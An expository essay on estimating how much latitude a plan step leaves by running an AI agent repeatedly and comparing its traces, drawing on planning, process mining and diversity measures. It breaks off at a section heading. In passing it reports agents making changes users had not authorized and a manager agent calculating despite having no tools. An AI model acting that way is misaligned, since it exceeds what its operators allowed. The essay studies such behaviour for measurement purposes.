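# Repeated agent runs as a measure of how much latitude a plan step leaves

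## What a plan step's latitude is and why repeated runs might reveal it

The latitude of a plan step is the range of materially different executions that its wording permits. A plan here is a list of things to do, written in ordinary language. It is now often carried out by an AI agent, a language model that runs commands, edits files and queries databases. Some steps leave much more latitude than others. "Delete the file /tmp/build.lock" leaves almost none, while "Tidy up the build directory" leaves so much that two careful people could each follow it faithfully and end up with different directories. Anyone who gives an agent a step like the second one has a practical reason to find out how much the results could differ, especially if the step deletes something.

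One way to find out how much latitude a plan step leaves is to read it closely, although its writers can easily see only what they meant. Another is to have an agent carry out the step many times from the same starting point and compare what it does. If ten runs end in four different results, the wording seems to have left room for at least four. That inference is partly right, but how far it holds depends on what varies from one run to the next.

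### Agents, runs and ten attempts at one step

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. The agent's state at round $r$, $S_r$, includes the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world (files, clocks, databases). From this state the model generates a text $Y_r$, which the surrounding software parses into an action $A_r$, such as a shell command. The environment then returns an observation $O_r$, and the software combines all of these into the state for the next round, $S_{r+1}$.

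The surrounding software, called the harness, supplies the model with context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The model and harness together make up the executor. A run is one attempt by one executor at a step from a given starting state. The trace is the recorded sequence of actions in the run, and the terminal state is the state of files, databases or checks when the run ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test such systems, defines the same three concepts as trial, transcript and outcome. It separates the transcript from the outcome because an agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but what matters is whether the database holds a reservation.

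The randomness arises when the model writes $Y_r$. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a decoding procedure usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A single different token can change a command, and every later round then starts from a different state. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the draw can in principle be reproduced by fixing the model, its context, the numerical environment and the state of the random number generator. In ordinary use, few of these are fixed, so the same request can lead to different work.

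Suppose an operator gives an agent the step "Archive the old log files on the staging server" ten times, restoring the server to the same condition before each run. A staging server is a machine where a team tests software before release. The numbers in the table below are invented but plausible. "Rotated logs" in the table are logs that the system has closed and renamed so that it can start new ones.

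| Runs | Which files | What the agent does | Originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Older than 30 days | Compresses them | Deletes them |
| 2 | Older than 90 days | Moves them uncompressed | None left in the old place |
| 1 | All rotated logs | Copies them | Keeps them |
| 1 | Everything older than 7 days | Compresses them | Deletes them |

### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

The ten runs differ over several words, and over some that are missing. Philosophers of language distinguish the possible causes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates each. "Bat" is ambiguous because it has two distinct meanings. "Bald" is vague because, although it has one meaning, it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply to some heads. "I am going to visit one of my sisters", said by someone with three, is underspecified because its meaning is clear but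 it leaves out which sister.

All three occur in the log-file step. "Archive" is ambiguous because it can mean packing files into an archive file or putting them in long-term storage. "On the staging server" is also grammatically ambiguous, since it may describe where the logs are or where the archive should go. "Old" is vague. The destination, the compression format and what happens to the originals are underspecified.

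Research papers use these terms less consistently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses "ambiguity" for both ambiguity proper ("harmful" can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm) and vagueness ("tall"), partly because the two can occur together. Even if "harmful" is taken to mean emotional harm, borderline cases remain. *LHAW* (2026), a study of incomplete instructions for long agent tasks, reserves "underspecification" for requests that lack information the agent needs to succeed. The log-file step might not be underspecified in that narrower sense, since an agent can finish it in several reasonable ways without asking anyone. The broader sense, in which an instruction lacks information that would settle how to carry it out, suits the question of latitude better.

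Careful drafting does not eliminate the problem. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) examines standards for communication protocols, which define message formats in a formal notation and message handling in prose. The formats allow an enormous number of field combinations, and for some of them the prose does not determine what the receiver should do, even though every sentence may be correct.

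The distinction matters for measurement because each kind of openness produces a different pattern of possible executions. An ambiguous word produces separate clusters, one per reading. A vague word produces a continuum (30 days, 31 days, 32 days) with no sharp cutoff. Missing details multiply the possibilities. Three possible destinations, two ways to handle the originals and four compression settings make 24 combinations, and different cutoffs for "old" add more.

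### The permitted set and the executor's distribution

A step's permitted set $P$ contains all executions that satisfy the step's wording in a given situation. Latitude is how much materially different conduct $P$ contains. The definition includes the situation because the same wording permits different things on different machines. For example, if a step says to delete old logs and the server's oldest log dates from yesterday, the only permitted execution may be to do nothing. "Materially different" also requires an equivalence rule for deciding when two runs count as the same execution, since no two traces match in every keystroke.

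Other writers have arrived at neighbouring ideas. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) defines the "softness" of a description as the diversity of valid interpretations that it permits. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, give a formal version. They start with a space $M$ of possible outputs and two sets of constraints, the explicit ones in the text, $C_{\exp}$, and the implicit ones that the user expects without stating them, $C_{\mathrm{imp}}$. The denotation of a task $T$ is the set of outputs that meet all of them:

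$$[\![T]\!] = \{\, y \in M : c(y) = 1 \text{ for all } c \in C_{\exp} \cup C_{\mathrm{imp}} \,\}$$

When all outputs are equally likely, their measure of a task's specificity is the logarithm of the size of $M$ minus the logarithm of the size of the denotation. If 32 of 1,024 possible outputs are acceptable, the task has $10 - 5 = 5$ bits of specificity and leaves 5 bits open.

$P$ is usually somewhat larger than this denotation because it depends on the wording alone. An agent that moves the old logs into a publicly readable web folder has arguably archived them, but in a way the operator would never accept. The distinction is not sharp, since what a word means in a given setting already includes some of what the speaker takes for granted. Wagner and colleagues separate indifference ("Use any reasonable color scheme"), where the speaker would accept any of the options, from delegation ("handle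 the deployment"), where the speaker trusts the listener to choose well and would reject some of the choices. The wording of two steps can therefore leave equally wide latitude, even though that latitude is harmless in one step and risky in the other.

Let $q$ be the executor's probability distribution over executions, so that $q(e)$ is the probability that a single run of the step, from the given starting state, produces execution $e$. Ten runs are ten draws from $q$. In the log-file example, they give rough estimates of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the probabilities of the four kinds of execution, and a thousand runs would give much more precise estimates. But these probabilities are not facts about $P$, however many runs there are. If the operator swaps in another model, $q$ changes but $P$ does not, because the wording of the step is the same.

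An estimate of latitude from runs can go wrong in two ways. The first is omission, where $P$ contains executions that don't appear in any run. The agent might have shipped the logs to cloud storage, or gathered old logs from other machines onto the staging server, which the grammar allows, but none of the ten runs did either. Sometimes the cause is only a small sample. An execution with a probability of 5 percent has about a 60 percent chance of not appearing in ten runs ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), but it will eventually appear with more runs. In other cases the executor almost always follows one default reading, and more runs don't reveal the alternatives.

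The second error is intrusion, where an agent executes the step in a way its wording forbids. A log from last week may not count as "old", and copying files while keeping the originals may be a backup rather than "archiving". An administrator who rejects both readings would rule out two of the four kinds of execution, halving the apparent latitude. Agents also make plain mistakes, and a botched run looks different from a good one without showing anything about what the step allows.

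An automatic check can correctly decide which runs fall outside $P$ only if it requires no more than the wording does. Anthropic reports a case from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of test tasks that agents carry out on a command line. A task may require a script without naming a file path, while the tests look for the script at one particular path. An agent that saves it elsewhere fails the test even though it followed the instruction. This error carries over to scores based on such checks, including pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed.

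Omission and intrusion can also offset each other in the count. If a step permits four kinds of execution, runs that show two of them and two forbidden kinds still give the correct count of four.

### Counting what a formal plan permits

None of this trouble arises when the plan is formal, because then one can compute latitude without running anything. The simplest case concerns the order of steps. A partial-order plan lists a set of actions together with the constraints on which must precede which, and leaves the rest open. Noor and Siddiqui (2026), in *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution*, measure the flexibility of such a plan by its flex, the share of action pairs that the plan leaves unordered. Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, write it as a formula. For $n$ actions,

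$$\text{flex} = 1 - \frac{|\prec|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $|\prec|$ is the number of ordered pairs, including those that follow from other orderings.

A plan might have four steps: (1) create an archive directory, (2) list the old files, (3) compress the listed files into the directory, and (4) save the list in the directory. Steps 3 and 4 each need both 1 and 2, so four of the six pairs of steps are ordered and the flex is $1 - 4/6 = 1/3$. The unordered pairs are 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, so the plan permits four sequences (1-2-3-4, 1-2-4-3, 2-1-3-4 and 2-1-4-3) out of the 24 possible without constraints.

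Flex and the number of possible sequences are different quantities, though. A different plan might be to (1) list the old files, (2) compress them, (3) delete the originals, and (4) mail the list to the administrator. Step 1 comes first, 2 precedes 3, and the mail can go out at any point after step 1. Again four of the six pairs have an order and flex is 1/3, but only three sequences are possible. The difference is larger in Noor and Siddiqui's example, a nine-action plan for a lift with two passengers. Conventional methods cannot remove any ordering from this plan, so its flex is 0. Grouping eight of the actions into two blocks, which can run in either order, leaves 16 of the 36 pairs unordered and raises flex to 0.44. Yet if each block must run without interruption, only two sequences are possible. Islam and colleagues caution that how well flex reflects practical adaptability depends on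 the domain.

Flex also covers only the order of actions. It takes the actions as given, whereas the ten log-file runs differ mainly in which actions they take. Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025), in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, count whole plans instead. Their input is a classical planning task, which consists of a starting state, a goal, and a set of operators with exact preconditions and effects. In their toy example, a researcher has to give a talk and may or may not get ready first. Two plans of at most four steps reach the goal, and "get ready" occurs in one of them, so its share of the plan space is 0.5. Their program, Planalyst, translates a task into a logical formula whose satisfying assignments correspond one to one to plans up to a chosen length, and then counts the assignments. It finished the count within 30 minutes for 335 of 1,094 benchmark tasks at the basic length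 limit, and for 170 when the limit was 50% higher. Some of the plan spaces held more than $10^{21}$ plans.

Planalyst can also draw uniformly at random from the permitted plans. An agent's runs do not sample plans this way. The figure of 0.5 describes the plan space, and a real researcher with this task might skip getting ready every morning.

Counting also works for specifications that describe behavior over time. Engineers write many of these in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "until" and "always" to ordinary logic. *A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (Íncer Romeo, Lohstroh and colleagues, 2018) measures a formula by the share of all possible histories that satisfy it. One example is $a \wedge (b \vee \mathbf{X}a)$, where $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next moment". Let $a$ stand for "the compressor is running" and $b$ for "the disk is nearly full". The formula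 then requires that the compressor is running now and that either the disk is nearly full now or the compressor is still running at the next moment. Three truth values matter, which gives eight combinations. Three of these satisfy the formula, so its measure is 3/8. If we also require that the disk is not nearly full now, only one combination satisfies both requirements, and the measure falls to 1/8. The calculation gives every history equal weight by design.

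Torfah and Zimmermann (2014), in *The Complexity of Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic*, study the form of model counting closest to latitude, which is counting the systems that would implement a specification. They recommend using this number to gauge how much room for choice a specification leaves and how much of that room a new requirement would remove. A satisfiable formula has infinitely many models, so one has to limit their size before counting them. For safety specifications, which require that something bad never happens, the running time of known algorithms grows only linearly with this size limit. It grows much faster with the length of the formula, doubly exponentially for counting single histories and triply exponentially for counting implementations. Torfah and Zimmermann do not consider this prohibitive, because specifications tend to be short.

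They also prove that even the easiest variant, counting histories up to a limit written out in unary, is #P-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem of counting solutions that can each be checked quickly, and computer scientists expect no fast general method for such problems. Recent advances in theory have not changed this in practice. In October 2026 two papers refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT requires exponential time, and both used algorithms that count satisfying assignments. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates when one of these algorithms would overtake the best older methods. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, this happens at about $2^{420}$ clauses, far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe, even after improvements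 lowered the figure from $2^{33858}$.

### Why ordinary language calls for sampling

These counts are hard to compute, but they are well defined because a formal specification supplies a space of candidates and a test that returns yes or no for each one. The instruction "Archive the old log files on the staging server" supplies neither. The candidates are whatever an agent with a command line could do, and nobody has a list of them. Wagner and colleagues define a constraint as a function that assigns each output a 0 or a 1, and "old" does not determine such a function because it does not specify where between last week and last year the cutoff falls.

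Counting the choices left open in a formal translation of the step can miss the original's latitude, because the translator has to make some of those choices to write it. Wagner and colleagues note that such a translation often resolves what the original left open, either by spelling out constraints or by picking among alternatives to which the speaker was indifferent. Once somebody has written "compress every file in /var/log older than 30 days, then delete the originals", a count measures only the latitude of that sentence and misses the disagreement over whether the cutoff should be 7, 30 or 90 days.

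An executor makes a translation of this kind every time it carries out the step, so repeated runs collect many translations without anyone having to list the candidates or define "old" in advance. *LHAW* already uses this idea to sort instructions. It removes information from tasks, has agents attempt each altered task several times, and classifies the task as outcome-critical, divergent or benign according to whether the terminal states diverge and how the agents behave.

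Repeated runs can show the minimum latitude a step leaves, but not the maximum. If the operator accepts all four kinds of execution in the log-file example as fair readings of the step, then its latitude covers at least four, and no further evidence will lower that minimum. If the agent had compressed the files older than 30 days and deleted the originals in all ten runs, the operator would have learned a lot about the agent's habits but little about the step's latitude.

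## Deciding when two runs are the same execution

The ten log-file runs fall into four kinds if we compare which files the agent picked and what it did with them. Comparing the exact commands would give more kinds, because one run might pass the old logs to `gzip` one at a time, another might pack them into a single file, and another might do the same work in a short Python script. If the agent also puts the current time into the archive's name, no two runs share the same commands. An operator who only checks whether the logs are still where they were will find two kinds.

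| What has to match | Sizes of the groups | Number of kinds |
|---|---|---|
| The exact commands | ten groups of 1 | 10 |
| Which files, and what the agent does with them | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 4 |
| The operation alone (compress, move or copy) | 7, 2, 1 | 3 |
| Whether the originals stay in the old place | 9, 1 | 2 |

All four counts are correct, because the number of executions in a set of runs, like the number in the permitted set, depends on the equivalence rule. Under the strictest rule, even "Delete the file /tmp/build.lock" has enormous latitude, because an agent can do it with `rm`, `rm -f`, `unlink` or a line of Python, from any directory. The deletion step has less latitude than "Tidy up the build directory" only under a rule that ignores such differences.

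Rules that sound alike can sort the runs differently. The two runs that moved the logs left nothing in the old place, but the uncompressed files still exist elsewhere. If the operator asks whether the uncompressed originals exist anywhere, those two runs belong with the one that made copies, and the split is 7 to 3 instead of 9 to 1.

Counting runs as the same when they are "close enough" doesn't work, because the matches may not divide the runs into groups. Suppose a step refers to "old" logs on a server, and two runs match when their cutoffs for "old" are within a week of each other. Then 30 days matches 35 and 35 matches 40, but 30 does not match 40. This problem is likely when a step uses vague words. One way around it is to compare the files that each run touched. The runs with 30-day and 35-day cutoffs then match unless the server has a log between 30 and 35 days old.

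### What there is to compare

The simplest method is to compare the runs' actions in order. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had agents built on four models answer 200 questions ten times each. The agents had only three tools (search, retrieve and finish), yet ten runs of a question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences on average, depending on the model. Tool names may be almost useless for telling the log-file agent's runs apart, because it does everything through one tool, the command line, so one has to compare the contents of the commands.

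Runs look more alike when the comparison leaves out the order of actions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with five runs per task on two benchmarks. They found that how often each type of action occurred was substantially more consistent across runs than the order of the actions. Whether order matters depends on the step. An agent can create the archive directory before or after it lists the old files, but it should check the archive before it deletes the originals.

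The arguments of the tool calls contain much of what an operator cares about. Two runs can both find old logs, compress them and delete the originals, but one may use a cutoff of 7 days and the other 30. Requiring arguments to match exactly is too strict, since "Alice" and "alice" may retrieve the same contact. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong et al., 2026) compares meanings instead. It sets the distance between two actions to 0 if each entails the other, 1 if either contradicts the other, and 0.5 otherwise. This can allow for differences in phrasing, but the text of two commands doesn't always show whether they are equivalent. `rm *.log` and `rm a.log b.log` do the same thing only if those two files are the only logs in the directory.

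An agent's closing message is easy to collect but hard to compare. Mehta scored Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers against a reference and found 43.6% correct by exact match, but 81.5% correct when one answer only had to contain the other. Even the looser rule rejected "Pasek and Paul" where the reference had "Pasek & Paul". Comparing closing messages can also miss real differences, since two runs can read different files and end in identical reports.

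Comparing terminal states avoids most of these difficulties. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, a run succeeds if it leaves the database in a state equivalent to a target state. As *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out, many different sequences of actions can therefore be correct. *LHAW* also compares terminal states, and researchers who group generated programs by their output on test inputs do something similar. This approach still needs a rule for when two states count as the same. A `gzip` file can carry a timestamp, so two archives of the same logs may not be byte-identical, and it makes more sense to compare their unpacked contents.

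If the states are not available, a language model can read two traces and judge whether they reached the same outcome. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, checked such a judge against database states on 1,365 pairs of runs. Its precision was 0.88 and its recall 0.93, so about one in eight of the pairs it called equivalent had ended in different states. That error rate may be tolerable for ranking agents, but it is less so if the missed difference is a deleted file.

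Bouchard and Chauhan also scored the same runs under several other rules to see whether agreement between runs predicts success. For one model on one benchmark, agreement on the set of action types predicted success better than chance (0.685, where 0.5 is chance), while agreement on their order did worse (0.29). The model succeeded on only about ten of the 200 tasks, so the exact figures mean little, but they show that changing only the rule can reverse the conclusion.

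A check on the terminal state can also miss changes it was not designed to detect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 11 models that each carried out 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Of the runs that reached the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change the user had not authorized, such as commenting on an internal ticket while answering a customer. Much of that figure comes from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts any change made before a clarifying question as unauthorized. On the other tasks, the share was 4.1%.

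For each successful change, the benchmark records the tool, the action, the object, the fields that changed, and whether the change reached anyone outside the workspace. It leaves out reads, failed calls and calls that change nothing. The benchmark checks these records against a list of authorized changes, but one could also compare them between runs. Two log-file runs would then match if they changed the same files in the same way, whatever commands they used. This comparison would miss differences in what the agents read, though, and an operator may well care whether an agent opened a confidential file.

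### Yagubyan's two metrics

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured two of these layers on the same runs. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, dating from 2024 or 2025, each carried out 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 traces. The ten tools, for contacts, email, calendars and the like, were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so differences between runs had to start with the models. The models ran at temperature 1.0, a common default for random sampling.

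The first metric, tool sequence similarity, compares the names of the tools in order. Let $s^{(j)}$ be the list of tool names in run $j$, and $N$ the number of runs. Then

$$\text{TSS} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{j<j'} \left( 1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(s^{(j)}, s^{(j')})}{\max(|s^{(j)}|, |s^{(j')}|)} \right)$$

where EditDist is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. A value of 1 means that all runs used the same tools in the same order.

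Argument consistency compares the inputs to those tools. Let $f_i^{(j)}$ be the set of argument names and values at step $i$ of run $j$, and let $S$ contain every combination of two runs and a step that both of them reach. Then

$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(j,j',i) \in S} \frac{|f_i^{(j)} \cap f_i^{(j')}|}{|f_i^{(j)} \cup f_i^{(j')}|}$$

which is the average share of arguments that two runs have in common at the same step.

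Suppose one run searches for an email, looks up the sender and creates a meeting, while another makes the same search and creates the same meeting without looking up the sender. One deletion turns the longer list into the shorter, so the sequence similarity is $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$. When the arguments are compared, step 1 scores 1. Step 2 scores 0 because the formula compares the lookup with the meeting, and the longer run's third step isn't scored because the other run has no third step. Argument consistency is therefore 1/2, although both runs created the same meeting. Yagubyan lists this mixing of the two layers among the study's limitations.

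Mean sequence similarity was 0.87 and mean argument consistency was 0.69. The closing messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases, even when the tool sequences were identical. The same agents can therefore seem fairly consistent or seem almost never to do the same thing twice, depending on whether one compares only tool names or only closing messages.

Yagubyan also scored every trace for correctness. Where sequence similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. Argument consistency had no significant relation to correctness ($r = 0.12$), and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. That is plausible for the wording of a search query, but it doesn't hold when measuring latitude. The scoring checks only key arguments, and for "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" it accepts any use of the calendar tool. A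 difference that doesn't change the score can still matter a great deal to the person who wrote the step, as with the argument that sets 7 or 30 days in the log-file example.

### Does ambiguity matter more than the model?

Four of the 19 tasks were deliberately underspecified, such as "What should I focus on this week?" Argument consistency averaged 0.52 on these tasks and 0.72 on the structured ones, while sequence similarity was 0.79 and 0.89. One would expect this pattern if runs reflect latitude, but the evidence is thin because there are only four underspecified tasks, and they are not vaguer wordings of the structured ones. A structured task such as "Schedule a 30-minute design review with Bob" involves a different kind of work, with a different number of sensible steps. Yagubyan also rates three of the structured tasks as easy and none of the ambiguous ones, so difficulty may account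 for part of the gap.

The significance test also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Yagubyan reports $t = 3.34$ and a p-value of 0.001 for the difference in argument consistency. Treating 24 ambiguous and 90 structured combinations of model and task as independent observations gives a similar $t$ ($0.74 \times \sqrt{24 \cdot 90 / 114} \approx 3.2$). But if six models all vary on the same odd task, their results are not six independent pieces of evidence about ambiguity. Yagubyan acknowledges that a statistical model with random effects for tasks would have been more appropriate.

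Yagubyan also concludes that ambiguity affects argument consistency more than the choice of model does, and advises engineers to clarify their tasks before they switch models. The comparison is between a Cohen's $d$ of 0.74 for ambiguity and an eta squared ($\eta^2$) of 0.08 for models, which are on different scales. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two means in units of standard deviation and can exceed 1, while eta squared is the share of the total variance associated with group membership.

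It is easy to convert one into the other. Let $w$ be the share of tasks that are ambiguous and $\sigma$ the standard deviation within each group. The two means are $d\sigma$ apart, which makes the variance between groups $w(1-w)d^2\sigma^2$, while the variance within groups is $\sigma^2$. Hence

$$\eta^2 = \frac{w(1-w)d^2}{w(1-w)d^2 + 1} = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + \frac{1}{w(1-w)}}$$

With $w = 4/19$, the term $1/(w(1-w))$ is $361/60 \approx 6.02$. For $d = 0.74$ this gives $0.548/(0.548 + 6.02) \approx 0.08$, the same as the effect of the model. For tool sequences, the same conversion shows a larger effect for the model.

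| | Ambiguous | Structured | Cohen's $d$ | $\eta^2$ for ambiguity | $\eta^2$ for model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument consistency | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Tool sequence similarity | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The model effect on arguments was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was smaller, because the same share of variance is harder to distinguish from noise when it is spread over six models instead of two groups.

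Eta squared depends on the mix of tasks, and if half of Yagubyan's tasks had been ambiguous, it would have risen to about 0.12 for the same $d$. But in the raw scores, ambiguity lowers argument consistency by 0.20, while the most and least consistent of the six models are 0.24 apart. Clarifying tasks may still be good advice, since it is often cheaper than changing models, but the study doesn't show that it has the larger effect.

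### Variants in process mining

Long before language models could act as agents, analysts of business processes had to decide which cases to treat as the same. Process mining reconstructs how work actually proceeds from the records that business software keeps. Its input is an event log, in which each event belongs to a case, such as one customer's order. Under the definition in *Tailoring Machine Learning for Process Mining* (2023), cases with the same sequence of activities belong to the same variant.

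The analyst decides what counts as the same activity. *Extracting and Pre-Processing Event Logs* (2022), a tutorial, makes this choice explicit in an "event classifier", the set of recorded attributes that identify an event. A different classifier gives different variants from the same log. *Defining Cases and Variants for Object-Centric Event Data* (2022) extends the idea to processes that involve several objects at once. It represents each execution as a graph and keeps only the object types, the order of events and one chosen attribute. Two executions are equivalent if their remaining graphs have the same structure and labels.

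In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to four agents that run a simulated coffee shop. Eighteen practitioners placed orders and produced 371 traces. Among similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time before making the drink in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in 4. When asked which views of the data were most valuable, 78% of the practitioners chose the variants, more than chose performance or compliance. Because the orders were not identical, some of the variation may come from the customers. Vu and colleagues also leave open how to tell a sensible adaptation from a breach of policy.

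Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, try to make such a distinction. They ran a calculator application 290 times on the same input, $1 + 2 - 3 \times 4 / 5$. One of its three agents breaks expressions down, another calculates with a tool for each operation, and a manager delegates the work. Fournier and colleagues identified each event by both agent and tool, which led to their main finding that the manager did arithmetic itself in most runs, although the developer had not explicitly given it any of the tools. With tool names alone, the manager's additions would have looked the same as the calculator's.

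Their method looks for points where the runs branch. A branch is an intended decision point if the application's specification calls for it, and an unintended variation point otherwise. To classify a branch, they describe it in a sentence and ask a language model to find a matching statement in the specification. One such sentence was that after the calculator divides, either the calculator or the manager does the addition. The model cited the instruction on the order of operations as implying this rule. But that instruction only puts addition after division and doesn't specify which of the two does the addition, which the developer still had to notice. Explicitly giving the manager an empty tool list did not fully stop it from calculating; only stricter wording in the task and the manager's description did.

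Whether a variation is intended is closely related to whether the step leaves latitude, but the two questions differ. When no statement in the specification matches a branch, the wording may forbid that branch or leave it open. The log-file step doesn't mention 30 or 90 days, so Fournier and colleagues' test would probably class the difference in cutoffs as unintended variation, even though it is a clear case of latitude. Their method can show where a specification doesn't address a choice, but somebody still has to decide whether both branches are allowed.

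### Choosing a rule

A good rule ignores differences that wouldn't matter to the plan's approver, the person who has to agree to the step before it runs. One can test a difference by asking the approver whether agreeing to one run would have covered another that differs only in that respect. For the log-file step, the approver would probably not mind a different archive name or a script in place of `gzip`, but would want to know which files the agent picked and whether the originals are gone. Applying this rule gives the same four kinds of execution as before.

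Whether two runs count as the same execution depends on what the step is for and how often the plan will run. Rabanser and colleagues note that varying sequences of actions complicate compliance audits, but for open-ended creative work they let evaluators leave such differences out of the consistency score. If the plan will run once, on this server, two cutoffs that select the same files are the same execution. If the step will run every week on fifty servers, those cutoffs will soon select different files, so the rule should count them as different executions.

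Comparing every pair of runs is impractical when there are many. David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) describe a shortcut in *Semantic Feature Analysis*. Their program clusters the outputs of repeated runs by meaning, has a language model name each cluster, then asks a judge or an expert user once which cluster is desirable and applies the answer to every run in that cluster. They didn't test this shortcut, because all their reported experiments used the benchmarks' own pass and fail labels instead. To measure latitude, the judge or user would also have to be asked whether the difference between two clusters matters, rather than which cluster is desirable. And the program may put "compressed the logs and deleted the originals" in the same cluster as "compressed the logs and kept the originals" because the texts are similar.

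The operator should settle the rule before counting, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that makes a step look as tight or as loose as one likes. If the approver is unsure whether a difference matters, it is safer to count the runs as different executions. An operator who has saved the full traces and terminal states can merge two kinds of execution later, but one who has saved only tool names cannot recover the cutoffs.

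## Turning grouped runs into a measure of spread

Once the operator has settled the equivalence rule, the ten log-file runs fall into four groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1. The simplest summary is the number of kinds of execution, here four, which gives a kind that occurred once the same weight as one that occurred six times. That suits latitude, because a step can permit an execution that an agent rarely picks. But the result is also four for a thousand runs in which 970 match and three other kinds appear ten times each, even though that agent is much more predictable.

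### Entropy and effective numbers

Shannon entropy takes the shares into account. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a run falls into kind $i$, which the share of runs estimates. Then

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

The logarithm measures how surprising each kind is, and the sum averages that surprise over the runs. For the log-file step, $H = 0.6 \times 0.74 + 0.2 \times 2.32 + 2 \times 0.1 \times 3.32 \approx 1.57$ bits. Entropy is 0 if all runs match. With four kinds, its maximum is 2 bits, reached when all four are equally common. The thousand runs above have an entropy of 0.24 bits.

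Entropies in bits are awkward to compare. Four equally common kinds have an entropy of 2 bits and eight have 3, so doubling the number of kinds raises the entropy by only half. *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025) gives this as the reason to convert entropy into an effective number, the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy. Here, the entropy of 1.57 bits gives an effective number of $2^{1.57} \approx 3.0$.

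The squared shares give another effective number. Their sum, $0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42$, estimates the chance that two runs match. With $k$ equally common kinds, that chance would be $1/k$, so the effective number is $1/0.42 \approx 2.4$.

All three numbers belong to one family, the Hill numbers, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species:

$$D_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i q_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

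Order $\alpha = 0$ gives the number of kinds (4), the limit at $\alpha = 1$ gives the number from entropy (3.0), and $\alpha = 2$ gives the number from squared shares (2.4). In *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Chiu and Chao (2016) interpret the value at $\alpha = 1$ as the effective number of common species and the value at $\alpha = 2$ as the effective number of dominant species. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) calls the order a "viewpoint parameter" because it expresses how much rare kinds matter to the person measuring diversity.

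Order 0 suits an operator who worries that a step might delete the wrong files, because it counts a single odd run in full. Order 2 is more useful to someone who wants next week's runs to resemble this week's. Entropy is a compromise between the two. If every run follows the step's wording, the entropy of the executor's distribution cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of permitted kinds, so it is a lower bound on latitude in bits. For example, in the measure of Wagner and colleagues, four equally acceptable executions leave 2 bits open, but the runs have an entropy of 1.57 bits because the agent favors one of them.

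### Executions that differ by degree

Hill numbers treat any two kinds as completely different. Yet the run that compressed everything older than 7 days did the same thing as the six runs with a 30-day cutoff, only to more files. Leinster and Cobbold proposed a version in 2012 that allows for this. It uses a similarity $z_{ij}$ between kinds $i$ and $j$, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies it to the places that appear in AI-generated images, gives the formula, here with the symbols used above:

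$$D_\alpha^{Z} = \Big(\sum_i q_i \Big(\sum_j z_{ij} q_j\Big)^{\alpha - 1}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The inner sum is the probability of getting something like kind $i$, with near matches counted in part.

Suppose the server has 100 logs older than 7 days, of which 80 are older than 30 days and 20 are older than 90. We can define the similarity of two cutoffs as the number of files both affect divided by the number either affects. The 7-day and 30-day runs then have a similarity of 0.8. If all other pairs have a similarity of 0, the order-2 number is $1/(0.42 + 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.8) \approx 1.9$ instead of 2.4, and the number from entropy falls from 3.0 to 2.3. If half the runs of a step use a 30-day cutoff and half use a 90-day cutoff, but the runs are otherwise identical, the similarity is $20/80 = 0.25$ and the order-2 number is 1.6 instead of 2.

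This also eases the problem that near matches may not divide the runs into groups, because nobody has to draw a line between groups. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) makes the same point about species whose boundaries are somewhat artificial. The difficulty is now in choosing the similarities. Two runs that share 80% of their files look much alike, but the other 20% may be the logs that an auditor needs, so it is safer to base the similarities on consequences than on file counts.

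### What ten runs miss

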